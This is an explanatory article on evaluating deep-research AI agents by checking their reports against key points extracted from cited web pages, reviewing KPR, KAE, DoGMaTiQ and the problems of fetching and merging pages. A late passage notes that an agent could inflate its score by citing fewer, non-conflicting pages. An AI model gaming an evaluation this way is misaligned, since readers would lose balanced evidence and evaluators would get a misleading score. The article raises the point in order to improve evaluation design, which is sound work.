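# Using key points from web sources to judge whether a research report is faithful to them

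## What it means for a research report to be faithful to its sources

A deep-research agent is an AI system that takes a broad question, searches the web over many steps, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI and Perplexity both offer one. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025), a test environment for such agents, describes them as combining repeated searches with multi-step reasoning to bring many sources together in one report. *DeepResearch Arena* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight systems on research tasks. On the English tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini deep-research model listed about 30 references per report, compared with about four for an ordinary GPT-4o model with web search.

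Few readers will open thirty source pages to check a research report against them, so researchers have looked for ways to automate the check. The usual way to grade a machine's answer is to compare it with an answer key, but a research report has none. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that two experts who take on the same question will write different reports that may be equally good. *LONG2RAG* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) raises the same problem for long answers in general, since a method that measures similarity to one "gold" answer has trouble recognising other correct answers. The source pages are a firmer point of comparison because, however much good reports differ, they shouldn't misstate the pages they cite.

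### Faithfulness, factual correctness and coverage

A research report is faithful when its claims agree with its sources. It is factually correct when its claims are true, whether or not the sources support them. Its coverage is how much of the important material in the sources it includes.

A made-up case shows how the three can differ. Suppose a user asks whether a new bridge toll has cut traffic, and the agent finds two pages. Page A, from the local transport office, has two relevant facts: car crossings fell by 12 percent in the toll's first year, and lorry crossings did not change. Page B, a newspaper article, states that the toll began in May 2021 and that island residents pay nothing. The toll actually began in March. The agent writes three sentences.

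| Sentence in the report | Page cited | Faithful? | Factually correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car crossings fell by 12 percent in the toll's first year. | A | Yes | Yes |
| The toll began in May 2021. | B | Yes | No, it began in March |
| Lorries pay twice as much as cars. | B | No, page B has nothing on prices | Yes |

The second sentence reproduces its source accurately but misinforms the reader. The third is true, perhaps because the model learned the fact in training, but a reader who follows the citation won't find it there. Coverage is measured over the whole report, which includes two of the four facts in the pages, so its coverage is one half. Without the missing fact about lorries, a reader may well conclude that the toll reduced all traffic.

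The distinction between faithful and factual text developed in research on automatic summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 BBC articles, each with four machine-written summaries and one by a journalist, and asked annotators to mark every part of a summary that the article did not support. They called these parts hallucinations and divided them into two kinds. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material from the article. For example, one summary called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article described him as a candidate's likely rival. Extrinsic hallucinations add material that is not in the article, even if it is true. One model correctly dated the mayoral election to 2016, although the article gave no year. Paraphrases, and anything a reader could infer from the article, counted as faithful.

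More than 70 percent of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90 percent of the extrinsic hallucinations were false, so unsupported statements were usually also wrong. The summaries came from the small summarizers of 2020. The proportion of unsupported statements that are false may be quite different for a current agent with extensive, accurate background knowledge.

An unfaithful sentence in a research report is often based on something the source does say. According to *Verified Misguidance* (2026), such a sentence typically drops a critical qualifier, reverses the direction of a finding, or attaches a claim to a context that changes its meaning. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research, includes a clear example. A report from a Qwen research agent cited a real appellate judgment about a family's property and said the court had regarded the arrangement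 as a gift contract. The judgment used the phrase "gift contract dispute" only as the name for that type of case, and the court had not held that the arrangement was a gift contract. Someone who checked only that the judgment existed and concerned family property would have accepted the citation.

Authors do not use these words consistently. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, define faithfulness as alignment with "the ground truth or source material", which also covers factual correctness. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) instead uses "factuality" for a score that depends only on whether the cited source supports the claim. The sentence about May 2021 would get full marks for factuality under that definition. Ben Avraham and colleagues created this situation by replacing true,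 well-cited claims with false claims whose citations also supported them. A citation score from DeepResearch Bench, an existing benchmark, did not change however many false claims they added.

In the key-point method, the "source" is the web page itself. In some agents, the component that writes the report works from short notes by other components. The annotators for *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) judged sentences against those notes, together with the agent's plan and its list of verified web addresses. That is a sensible way to find out which component made a mistake, but a sentence can match the note and still misstate the web page if the note was wrong.

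Within one system, faithfulness can also improve while coverage stays the same. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small language model write cited briefs on 63 research questions and varied how much of each retrieved source the model could see. When it saw 1,500 characters per source instead of 400, the share of cited claims that their sources supported, as judged by an automatic classifier, rose from 0.45 to 0.58. The share of relevant papers that the model cited stayed at about 0.40, since seeing more of each source did not add papers that the search had missed. This measures coverage of papers, not of the facts within them.

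### Two directions of checking

Source-to-report and report-to-source checks find different faults. The first tests whether facts from the sources appear in the report, and the second tests whether the cited pages support the report's claims.

A source-to-report check of the bridge report searches it for each of the four facts on the two pages. The fall in car crossings and the start date are there, but the lorry figure and the residents' exemption are missing. This check misses the report's sentence about lorry prices, because that sentence doesn't correspond to any fact on either page. A report-to-source check detects that sentence but not the missing lorry figure. Neither check detects that the start date is wrong, because both compare the report only with the pages and not with the facts about the bridge itself.

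The two checks overlap somewhat. If the first sentence had read "traffic of all kinds fell by 12 percent", a source-to-report check would find that it contradicts the fact about lorries, and a report-to-source check would find that page A does not support it. A source-to-report check can therefore catch a distortion, as long as the list includes the fact that exposes it. In the gift-contract case, the list would have to include what the court held.

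The choice of direction can decide which system looks better. Ning and colleagues ran both kinds of check on reports for 1,000 questions. Perplexity's deep-research system captured 72.5 percent of the key points from a set of relevant pages, while GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent, captured 60.6 percent. But GPT-Researcher scored higher on how well citations supported the claims attached to them, with 89.1 out of 100 against Perplexity's 55.7. Part of the citation gap may be an artefact, because commercial systems sometimes cited pages that the checking software could not fully retrieve.

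### The key-point method in outline

The key-point method is a source-to-report check in which a language model does most of the reading. In the version that Wan and colleagues built, it has five steps:

1. **Fetch.** Software opens each page that the report cites and saves the text.
2. **Extract.** A language model reads the page alongside the research question and lists the key points, short statements of fact that help to answer the question. With each one it stores a verbatim span, a passage copied word for word from the page as evidence.
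3. **Merge.** Several pages often carry the same fact, so the lists from all the pages go into a single list without duplicates.
4. **Judge.** A language model compares the report with one key point at a time and labels the point supported, omitted or contradicted.
5. **Score.** The share of key points under each label gives the report's scores.

For the bridge report, the list would have four key points, of which the report supports two and omits two. The sentence about lorry prices does not affect the score.

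The judge in step four does work that used to need a person. Older automatic measures such as ROUGE count the word sequences that two texts share, so they fail on paraphrase. For example, "car crossings fell by 12 percent" and "about an eighth fewer drivers used the bridge" share almost no words. A better test is whether one text entails the other, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. Maynez and colleagues found that automatic measures of entailment tracked human judgements of faithfulness more closely than ROUGE did. According to Malin and colleagues, language-model judges typically work this way, sorting pairs of texts into entailment, contradiction and neutral, which correspond roughly to supported, contradicted and omitted. Their review also found that a language-model judge is commonly the metric that agrees best with people.

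A vague report can be entirely faithful to its sources and still score badly on key points, because the two checks test entailment in opposite directions. In a report-to-source check the page must entail the report's claim, while in a key-point check the report must entail the key point. Suppose the bridge report contained only the words "car crossings fell". Page A entails that, so the sentence is faithful. But the sentence does not entail the key point, which includes the figure of 12 percent, so a strict judge would not label the point supported.

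### From nuggets to key points

The method is older than the language models that now run it. In the early 2000s, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of public evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST, had a track for question-answering systems. Most of its questions had short factual answers that an assessor could mark right or wrong, but definition questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" did not. NIST's *Proceedings* (2003) record that year as the first with significant participation in definition questions.

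In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees tested a way to grade such answers in a pilot with 25 questions. For each question, an assessor listed "information nuggets", facts that the assessor could judge as present or absent in a response, and marked some of them as vital. The list for "Who is Christopher Reeve?" had six nuggets, three of them vital: that he was an actor, his accident, and his treatment. A response with two of the three vital nuggets had a recall of 2/3. TREC adopted the method for 2003.

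Voorhees also found that assessors could check a response for listed facts, but that asking them to list every fact in a response was unworkable. She asked, for example, how many facts there are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". Measuring recall alone was not enough either, because a system that returned the entire document collection would get a perfect score. She therefore penalised length, which she called a crude approximation.

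Language models have since taken over the assessor's work. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) used one to write the nuggets and look for them in answers from a 2024 TREC track. They say that they measure only recall and do not check citations. In *NUGGETINDEX*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026) see evaluation in this field as shifting generally toward nugget-based scoring.

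Qi and colleagues introduced key point recall (KPR), the share of key points that an answer supports. They gave models 280 questions, each with five retrieved documents, and measured how much of the useful material in those documents appeared in the answers. They said they focused on coverage because earlier metrics for long answers had concentrated on faithfulness.

In May 2025, DeepResearchGym applied KPR to the reports of deep-research agents. Ning and colleagues took their key points from pages that people had clicked on after typing the same question into a search engine. They also added key point contradiction (KPC), the share of key points that the report contradicts. They group both scores under "report relevance" and assess faithfulness separately, by checking the report against its sources. So this too measures coverage, and it could hardly measure faithfulness fully, since an agent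 may never have seen the pages that people clicked on.

Wan and colleagues' Keypoint-Aligned Evaluation (KAE), published in September 2025, instead takes its key points from the pages that the report itself cites. Of the three, only KAE is intended to measure faithfulness. The notes on its extraction prompt describe key points as evidence "crucial for evaluating response faithfulness". Using cited pages gives that description some basis, because a conflict with a page matters more when the report has offered that page as evidence. But Wan and colleagues also present KAE as a measure of "factual correctness and grounding", and they treat a high share of supported key points as a sign of comprehensive coverage, so they use one set of scores for all three properties. A contradicted key point is direct evidence of unfaithfulness, while an omitted one may only mean that the report is incomplete.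 KAE also still starts from key points in the sources rather than claims in the report, so it would miss the invented citation for lorry prices as easily as KPR would.

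## From a web page to a list of key points

### Which pages supply the key points

An evaluator first has to decide where the key points will come from, and that choice largely determines what the score means. In the bridge example, they came from the two pages the report cited. They could instead have come from pages other people had read about the toll, or from a search the evaluator ran separately.

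Wan and colleagues take the key points from the pages that each report cites, so every report gets its own list. One agent's report may be judged against the facts on four pages and another's against the facts on thirty, including pages the agent may have used for a single figure. A difference between their scores can therefore come from the lists as much as from the reports. An agent also loses no points for missing the best page on the subject, because the facts on that page never enter its list.

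Ning and colleagues use pages that people clicked on. Their questions come from Researchy Questions, a dataset of about 96,000 queries from Bing's search logs, and they chose the 1,000 test questions with the most clicked pages. Every system is scored against the same list for a question, which makes the scores comparable. But a click shows only that someone opened a page, not that it was right or useful. The clicked pages also come from ClueWeb22, a snapshot of the web from 2022, so a good answer written today to one of the dataset's questions, such as "Why gas prices are so high" or "Why is there a chip shortage", may have little in common with what people read then.

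Qi and colleagues avoid both problems by controlling what the model reads. They split each question into sub-questions, ran these through two search services, saved the full text of the results and kept the five most relevant documents. They gave the model all five and told it to include as many important points from them as possible. The test therefore covers reading and writing but not search, and any key point missing from the answer is one the model was given and left out.

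The evaluator can also do the searching. In *Clarify-Then-Search*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search agent does better on a vague question if a model first asks the user to clarify it. For each of 518 queries based on Baidu searches, they ran an agent called WebDancer once on the complete version of the question and saved its answer and evidence. A language model turned these into a fixed list of key points, each with the identifiers of its sources and a weight from 1 to 3. When WebDancer worked from the vague version without clarification, it recovered an average of 19.4 percent of the weighted key points. The list contains only what one agent found in one run, and a second run on the complete question might well miss some of it too. In DREAM, Ben Avraham and colleagues also search for fresh pages.

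| Source of the key points | Used by | Same list for every system? | What a missing key point means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages the report cites | Wan and colleagues | No | The agent cited the page but left out the fact |
| Pages people clicked on | Ning and colleagues | Yes | The report lacks a fact that searchers may have read, perhaps on a page the agent never saw |
| Pages given to the model | Qi and colleagues | Yes | The model had the fact and left it out |
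| Pages from the evaluator's own search | Huang and colleagues | Yes | The answer lacks something that another search found |

The cited pages are the best for testing faithfulness, but they are also the hardest to work with, because the evaluator has to open whatever URLs the agent cited.

### Getting the text

Wan and colleagues send the cited addresses to a Jina AI service that opens each page and returns its text. The service reads the live web, so the evaluator gets the page as it is on the day of the evaluation. Ning and colleagues built a test environment where the agent searches pages stored from a fixed crawl, and the evaluator can later retrieve the same text by its address. They did this because the live page may have changed or disappeared since the crawl. The stored pages don't help with a commercial agent that searches the live web and cites pages outside the crawl.

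Some cited links do not work. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in answers from ten commercial systems. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep-research agent, 18.5 percent of links returned an error or did not respond, compared with 10.1 percent for OpenAI's deep-research agent and 6.8 percent across eight ordinary models with web search.

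Rao and colleagues then looked for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. About two thirds of OpenAI's dead links had a stored copy, so those pages had once existed. Most of Gemini's had none, and the researchers conclude that the model probably made those addresses up. They call their figures for invented addresses lower bounds, but their method also counts a real page as invented if the archive never saved it. When three models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) could check their links with a tool before answering, the share of dead links fell below 1 percent for each.

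A working address may still not deliver the page. Web servers answer each request with a status code, and 200 means success. In October 2026, Zhang fetched 4,795 pages cited in ExpertQA, a dataset of specialists' questions with sourced answers (*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, 2026). A plain download got a 200 for 52.1 percent of the pages, and servers refused it access to 25.7 percent. Of the pages that returned a 200, 23.2 percent lacked the main content, so a plain download got usable text from only about 40 percent of the cited pages. The dataset dates from 2024, so a new report should lose fewer pages to age, but it would face the same blocking.

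Instead of the article, the software may receive a CAPTCHA, a cookie notice, the site's home page, or an empty page frame that fills only when a browser runs its scripts. Paywalls cause similar trouble. *VeriTrace* (2026), which describes a research agent, reports that many restricted pages return only a teaser, but with HTTP code 200, which normally means success. The agent's page reader therefore ignores the code and looks for wording such as "log in to view" in the text.

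Across all the groups of sites in the study, a real browser received code 200 for 43.5 percent of the pages that had blocked Zhang's simpler software, though some of those responses were again not the real page. The median page took 19.7 seconds to load in the browser, compared with 1.6 seconds for a plain download.

Evaluators who use browsers to open cited pages report very different success rates. The crawler for *Verified Misguidance* tried a browser first and still retrieved only 58.3 percent of 396,670 cited addresses. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found that more than 94 percent of links worked for 12 of the 14 models they tested. The difference is probably due partly to what each team counted. Onweller and colleagues counted a link as working if it returned accessible content, and they describe no test for human-verification pages or teasers.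 The *Verified Misguidance* crawler rejected text that was too short or looked like a blocking message, and it often failed on PDFs and other files that were not ordinary web pages. The two studies also covered different systems.

Some kinds of pages drop out more often than others. In *Verified Misguidance*, forums and question-and-answer sites made up 16.6 percent of the sources before crawling and 8.6 percent afterwards. Among the cited pages that Zhang fetched, four document and scholarly sites, including Springer and BioMed Central, accounted for 67 percent of the block pages and human-verification tests returned with HTTP status code 200. A medical report that relies on journal articles could therefore end up with a key-point list drawn mostly from the news stories it also cites.

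Other failures start in the evaluator's software. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) traces failed requests to Jina's reader to malformed addresses, timeouts and limits on the number of requests. In one case, the program that collects links from a report had recorded a journal reference, including authors and page numbers, as a web address.

One way to retrieve a page is to try several methods in turn. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical summaries in Google search, started with a direct request, then tried a text-extraction tool, a browser, a simplified mobile version of the page, Jina's reader and finally a copy from the Wayback Machine. Each step recovers more pages, but an archived copy may differ from the version the agent read.

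### Changed and shortened pages

If a page has changed since the agent read it, the evaluator may find a conflict where the agent made no mistake. To estimate how often cited pages change, Zhang compared claims in ExpertQA with the current text of their sources. Zhang found a rate of 5.8 percent when excluding responses without usable content, and 21.9 percent when counting every response with code 200 as the page. Most of the apparent change therefore came from problems fetching the pages. An evaluator can keep real changes from affecting the results by saving each page when the agent reads it.

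Length limits cause an error that is harder to notice. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters before asking a model whether they were relevant to a claim. That may be enough text to recognise a topic, but it would be a poor basis for a list of key points. The documents that Qi and colleagues collected averaged 2,444 words, so a cut at 5,000 characters would remove well over half of a typical one and every key point in that part.

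The agent may also have read less than the evaluator. Qi and colleagues tested this by shortening the documents that models received while still scoring their answers against key points from the full text. GPT-4o's answers supported 57.9 percent of the key points when it read whole documents, 40.3 percent when it read snippets and 34.2 percent when it read summaries. A low score can therefore result from the tool that supplies the agent's text, even if the agent uses that text well.

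When a cited page can't be read, a report-to-source check can make a sound citation look unsupported. In Wan and colleagues' formula, which checks in the opposite direction, a page that yields no text adds no key points. Citing an address that does not exist therefore doesn't lower a report's score, and it leaves the report with fewer facts to cover. They do not report how many cited pages failed to load, so it is hard to tell how much of each report's evidence its score reflects.

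If the text of a cookie notice or error page reaches the extraction model, the model may turn it into key points. Simple tests catch most of these pages. Zhang combined text length, a comparison with the site's response to a made-up address, and a check for redirects to the home page. Together, these tests caught 86 percent of the unusable responses in a reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the good ones. Zhang recommends that evaluations report the outcome of each fetch. A key-point score would also be easier to interpret alongside the share of cited pages the evaluator could read.

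### The extraction prompt

Once the evaluator has the text, a language model turns it into key points. Qi and colleagues wrote the original prompt for this. Ning and colleagues state that theirs follows it, and Wan and colleagues' version is very similar. The model receives the research question and the text of a page, with instructions that amount to the following:

- List the points in the text that directly help to answer the question.
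- State each point briefly. A summary is fine, but add no commentary.
- With each point, give one or more passages from the text that entail it. Copy each passage as one continuous piece, without changing a word.
- Return everything in a fixed format, so that software can separate the points from the passages.

Suppose page A in the bridge example contains the sentence "Goods vehicle numbers held steady at about 900 a day." The model could return the key point "Lorry crossings did not change after the toll began", with that sentence as the verbatim span. The model should leave out the transport office's opening hours and the history of the bridge.

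The later versions emphasize this selection more. Ning and colleagues tell the model that key points are not simply the page's main content, and Wan and colleagues ask for specific evidence rather than sentences of general importance. Without a question to guide it, a model could extract dozens of facts from a long page, and a report would lose marks for omitting facts its reader didn't need.

Selecting only points that answer the question can also remove facts that would expose a distortion. Suppose page A has a footnote that the traffic counters were out of order for two months. The footnote does not directly answer whether the toll cut traffic, so the model may skip it. A report that presented the 12 percent fall as precise would then mislead readers without contradicting any key point on the list.

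### Checking the verbatim spans

A model can invent a supporting passage as easily as any other text. Because the prompt requires exact copies, an ordinary program can detect this by searching the saved page for each passage, ignoring differences in spacing, line breaks and the style of quotation marks. If the program finds no match, the model has altered or invented the passage, and the evaluator can discard the point or run the extraction again. The program must search the same text that the model read, since a page fetched later may have changed.

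An exact match proves only that the words are on the page. In the gift-contract case from *LegalCiteTrust*, the phrase "gift contract dispute" appeared in the judgment. A key point stating that the court had found a gift contract could use that phrase as its span and pass the string match, but it would still be wrong. To catch this error, a person or a second model has to judge whether the passage, read in context, entails the point.

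None of the three papers describes a string match, though Qi and colleagues had people check whether each point in their final dataset was in the document. Their annotation tool highlighted the passage behind a point, but they warned annotators in the manual that the highlighting "may not be 100% accurate" and told them to read the rest of the document if necessary.

For the next step, the prompts from both Wan and colleagues and Ning and colleagues give the judge the key point and the report but not the span, so a key point that misstates its page counts toward the score as if it were correct. Under KAE, the judge could then label a report "contradicted" even though it describes the page accurately.

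### What happened when people checked the points

Qi and colleagues carried out by far the most thorough audit of the three. They extracted points with GPT-4 Turbo in several rounds, each time prompting the model to look for information it had missed. The same model then removed duplicates, which left 28,611 candidate points for 560 questions, or about 51 per question.

The first check was whether the model had missed any key points. People identified the key points themselves in the documents for ten questions, and the model's list contained 98.5 percent of them. Ten questions is a small sample, but the result suggests that repeated extraction finds nearly everything a person would.

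In a sample of the candidates, only about 30 percent met the definition of a key point. Most of the others were relevant to the question but not needed to answer it. The formal definition requires information that is "necessary and sufficient" for a complete answer, a standard hardly any single fact could meet. Under the annotation manual's more practical test, a key point must answer the question directly rather than just give background.

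To reduce the work for annotators, they filtered the candidates with another language model, Llama 3 70B. They asked it whether each point could directly help to answer the question, and instead of taking its one-word reply they compared how strongly it leaned towards "yes" and "no":

score = exp(*y*) / (exp(*y*) + exp(*n*))

Here *y* and *n* are the model's raw scores for the two replies, so the result lies between 0 and 1. They kept the 8,457 points that scored above 0.7. They chose this threshold after two annotators labelled 1,051 points from 20 questions, and report a false positive rate of 8.7 percent.

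It isn't clear what that rate measures. Qi and colleagues define it as the share of "erroneously identified non-key points among the filtered points". If "filtered" means the points that passed the filter, more than nine in ten of them should have been genuine key points, yet annotators later rejected over 40 percent of them. If it means the points that the filter removed, about 1,750 genuine key points were lost, and the recall of 98.5 percent no longer applies to the final list.

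Four students of English then annotated the remaining points, each taking 140 questions. They decided whether each point was in the document and whether it was a key point. Because of concerns about quality, Qi and colleagues used only two students' annotations, which reduced the dataset to 280 questions. Those questions had 3,651 points after the filter, and the annotators kept 2,055, or 56.3 percent.

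| Stage | Questions | Points | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| After repeated extraction and removal of duplicates | 560 | 28,611 | 51 |
| After the filter at 0.7 | 560 | 8,457 | 15 |
| The questions in the final dataset, before annotation | 280 | 3,651 | 13 |
| After annotation | 280 | 2,055 | 7 |

Annotators kept about one candidate point in seven. The paper gives a single total for the points they rejected, combining those that were not in the document with those that were not important enough. Readers therefore can't tell how often the model invented a point, which would be the more useful number for a test of faithfulness.

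The two annotators whose work was good enough to keep also disagreed fairly often. On 200 points that both had labelled, their kappa score was 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected from random labelling and 1 is perfect agreement. This means they chose the same label for roughly 70 to 80 percent of the points, depending on how many options the calculation included. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the task itself, since two careful readers can differ about whether a fact is essential or only background.

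### The later benchmarks

Ning et al. and Wan et al. adopted the prompt for their benchmarks, but neither paper describes a filter like the 0.7 relevance threshold or a round in which people removed bad points. Both papers include human studies, but the participants assessed finished reports and did not check the key points.

Such a filter would be hard to add to KAE. Qi and colleagues had to check their list only once, because every model answered from the same documents. In KAE, each report cites its own pages, so people would have to check a new list for every report, and the evaluation would no longer be automatic.

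If the unfiltered lists resemble the 28,611 candidates, most of their points are background, and many of the omissions counted against a report are sensible editing. The lists may well contain less background than that, because a single extraction pass should gather fewer marginal facts than repeated rounds that ask the model for more, and newer models, such as the Gemini 2.5 Flash that Wan and colleagues use, may select better than GPT-4 Turbo did. But neither team reports checking its key points, so the 98.5 percent recall and the human verification apply only to the older dataset, even though the newer lists reuse its prompt.

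### Learning which facts matter

*DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to replace the human filter with a trained one. It generates nuggets for TREC tasks in which systems write English reports from news articles in several languages. Each nugget is a question with one or more acceptable answers. For example, "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?" can have both "305 feet" and "93 meters" as answers, whereas a list of statements might count the same fact twice.

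A search system supplies the articles. A language model first summarises each one, because earlier work had found that models focus on minor details when they write questions from a full document. The model then writes one to six question-and-answer pairs from each summary. The system then groups questions that mean the same thing and removes answers that look implausible.

To choose the final 20 nuggets for a topic, the system rates each candidate on 19 criteria, including clarity, relevance and how well it fits the user's goal. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, combines the ratings. Li and colleagues trained it with nuggets written by people as good examples and generated nuggets that matched none of them as bad examples. The training depends on people's judgements, but the trained classifier can be reused on new topics.

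The main test was whether these nuggets rank systems in the same order as nuggets written by people. On 59 sets of reports from a 2025 TREC task, with the same automatic judge in both cases, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.734. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. A value of 0.734 means that the two rankings put about 87 percent of system pairs in the same order.

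The final selection made much of the difference. Twenty nuggets picked at random from the same candidates gave a tau of 0.591, and the twenty that appeared most often across the articles gave 0.541. Perhaps nearly every report includes the most repeated facts, so they do little to distinguish good systems from weak ones. GINGER, an earlier system that also generates nuggets from documents, reached 0.640.

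Agreement was lower when people had both written the nuggets and judged the reports, with a tau of 0.505 on the 2025 task and 0.586 on a similar task from 2024. Even with human nuggets, the automatic judge reached only 0.578 and 0.630, so the judge accounted for more of the shortfall than the generated nuggets did.

The model used to extract key points also affects how well the results match human judgment. When Li and colleagues generated the nuggets with Llama instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tau against the ranking from human nuggets fell from 0.734 to 0.319. They attribute the drop mainly to inflated scores for ten of the 59 entries, which came from a report writer that also used Llama to generate nuggets. The scores were presumably inflated because Llama had selected similar facts for the reports and for the test. An evaluator can reduce this risk by extracting key points with a model from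 a different family than the one that wrote the report.

The design has a weakness as a test of faithfulness that the older prompt avoids. The system records which articles an answer came from, but Li and colleagues do not describe any verbatim spans from those articles. The model also writes its questions from a summary, so a mistake in the summary can carry over into the nugget, and string matching would not catch it.

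The generated lists differ from human ones far more than one would expect from the rankings. For a topic about the Murchison meteorite, Li and colleagues paired each of ten human nuggets with the most similar generated one, and only two pairs clearly covered the same information. Scores on single topics also varied widely, even though the averages over 16 topics ranked the systems well. A single report graded with one generated list could therefore get a noticeably different score with another reasonable list.

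## Merging key points when pages repeat or contradict each other

After extraction, the evaluator has a separate list of key points for each page, and the lists overlap. Suppose three newspapers repeat the transport office's finding that car crossings fell by 12 percent. That fact appears four times, while the lorry figure, the start date and the residents' exemption appear once each. A report that contains only the 12 percent figure supports four of the seven points, or 57 percent. If the evaluator merges the four copies first, the same report supports one of four points, or 25 percent.

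Merging gives every fact the same weight, however many pages state it. Without merging, a report could score well just by repeating the best-known facts.

### How merging changes the points

Ning and colleagues prompt a language model to combine duplicates into one representative point, keep all the original information, add nothing new and limit each point to a single idea. It can be hard to do all of this at once. If one page reports that car crossings fell by 12 percent and another adds that most of the fall came at rush hour, the merged point has to include both facts. A report that gives only the overall fall would support the first page's point but only partly support the merged one.

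Qi and colleagues describe their merged points as "a more general expression" of the originals, and generalising can have the opposite effect. If the model merges the same two points into "car crossings fell after the toll", even a vague report supports the merged point. The score can therefore rise or fall with the wording of the merged points, even when the report and its sources stay the same.

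When one point bundles several facts, a report gets credit for all of them or none. One key point in Qi and colleagues' dataset names five music-licensing terms that independent artists need to understand. In their example of a missed point, an answer covered only two of these terms, synchronisation and master use licences. If each term had been a separate point, the answer would have received two fifths of the credit. The paper doesn't show whether merging produced this point, but merging related facts can easily produce others like it.

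A merged point also looks the same to the judge whether it came from one page or ten. Ning and colleagues have the model list the original points behind each merged one, so an evaluator could work out how many pages carried a fact, but their KPR formula weights all points equally. Counting pages would not show how strong the evidence is. The three newspapers in the example copied the transport office, so they add no new evidence. If three separate traffic counts had each found a fall of 12 percent, the finding would be much stronger, and leaving it out of the report would be a more serious fault. The reference answers in *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, record whether independent public sources agree or diverge, or whether there is only one.

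### Checking the merge

Qi and colleagues had the model list the numbers of the original points under each merged point, then checked that every original appeared under exactly one. Suppose the model receives five points and returns three:

- Merged point A covers originals 1 and 3.
- Merged point B covers originals 2 and 3.
- Merged point C covers original 4.

Original 3 appears twice, so a report could get credit for the same fact twice. Original 5 is missing, so the score no longer depends on it. A simple program can find both errors by counting how often each number appears.

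The count does not test the text of the merged points. The model could list originals 4 and 5 under one point and then write a sentence that leaves out the content of 5. It could also merge two facts that don't belong together, and the numbers would still add up. Qi and colleagues do not report how often their test found an error. Ning and colleagues ask the model for the same numbers but do not describe checking them.

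Wan and colleagues give the merging step only as a formula:

UEK = Dedup(⋃ *K*ᵤ)

Here *K*ᵤ is the list of key points from the cited page *u*, and UEK, short for Unified Evidence Keypoints, is the combined list without duplicates. The paper's appendix prints seven prompts, but none for this step, so it is unclear how the software recognises a duplicate. This matters most with numbers, because a program that compares wording might delete "rose by 7 percent" as a repeat of "rose by 4 percent", which differs by only one character.

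A program that merges less readily leaves more repeats in the list. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested their matching software on 500 pairs of names. Its false-merge rate was 1.6 percent, but it linked only 60 percent of the names that referred to the same thing.

### Two pages with different figures

Suppose the bridge report also has to cover whether drivers switched to the ferry. Page C, a newspaper story, says ferry passengers rose 7 percent during the toll's first year, based on a provisional count. Page D, the ferry company's annual report, gives 4 percent and explains that the provisional count included some tickets twice. Three reports each cite both pages and support the four earlier key points about the bridge, but differ in what they say about the ferry.

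Ning and colleagues tell their model to merge contradictory points into one that presents both sides, in the form "Sources claim that X, while other sources claim that Y". Wan and colleagues' formula only removes duplicates, so two different figures both stay on the list.

| What the report gives | Duplicates removed, both figures stay (6 points) | Contradiction fused into one point (5 points) |
|---|---|---|
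| 4 percent | 5 supported, 1 contradicted | 4 supported; the fifth depends on the judge |
| 7 percent | 5 supported, 1 contradicted | 4 supported; the fifth depends on the judge |
| Both, with the reason they differ | 5 supported; the sixth depends on the judge | 5 supported |

When both figures stay on the list, the report that gives 4 percent has a contradiction rate of 17 percent, although its figure comes from the better source. The report that gives 7 percent gets the same scores. The report with both figures is harder to label, because it both explains and negates the 7 percent figure. Under Wan and colleagues' judge prompt, explaining a point is support and negating it is contradiction.

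An agent could raise its score by citing fewer pages. If the report that gives 4 percent stopped citing page C, the 7 percent point would no longer be on the list, and the report would support five points out of five. A report that gave 7 percent and cited only page C would also get full marks. An agent that compares two sources and shows the reader both can therefore score lower than one that stops at the first page it finds.

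When the model merges the two figures into one key point, the judge has to decide whether a report that gives only one of them reflects the point. If a report gives only 4 percent, a strict judge would label the point omitted because the report doesn't mention any disagreement. A lenient judge might accept one figure as enough, and another might see a contradiction because 4 percent is incompatible with 7 percent. Under each of these readings, a report that gives only 7 percent would get the same label as one that gives only 4 percent. The report that gives both figures and explains the difference scores best, as it should. But a report that says "estimates range from 4 to 7 percent" would probably score just as well, even though it would leave the reader thinking that the true figure is uncertain.

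A careless report could also do well under either rule. If its summary gives 4 percent and a later section gives 7 percent without comment, the judge can find both figures. *TVIR* (2026), which deals with research agents that combine text and images, counts two statements in a report as contradictory if they cannot both be true and the report offers no explanation, condition or update that resolves the conflict. Under this definition, the careless report contradicts itself, but the report that explains the double counting does not.

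The judge also needs a rule for figures that a report mentions but rejects. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gave agents fabricated files and access to public evidence, then checked whether their reports adopted the false claims. It counts a claim as adopted only if the report's own conclusions present it as true or best supported, not if the report just quotes it or contrasts it with stronger evidence. By this standard, the report with both ferry figures adopts only 4 percent. An evaluator would still need to know which figure the report ought to adopt, and neither way of merging records that.

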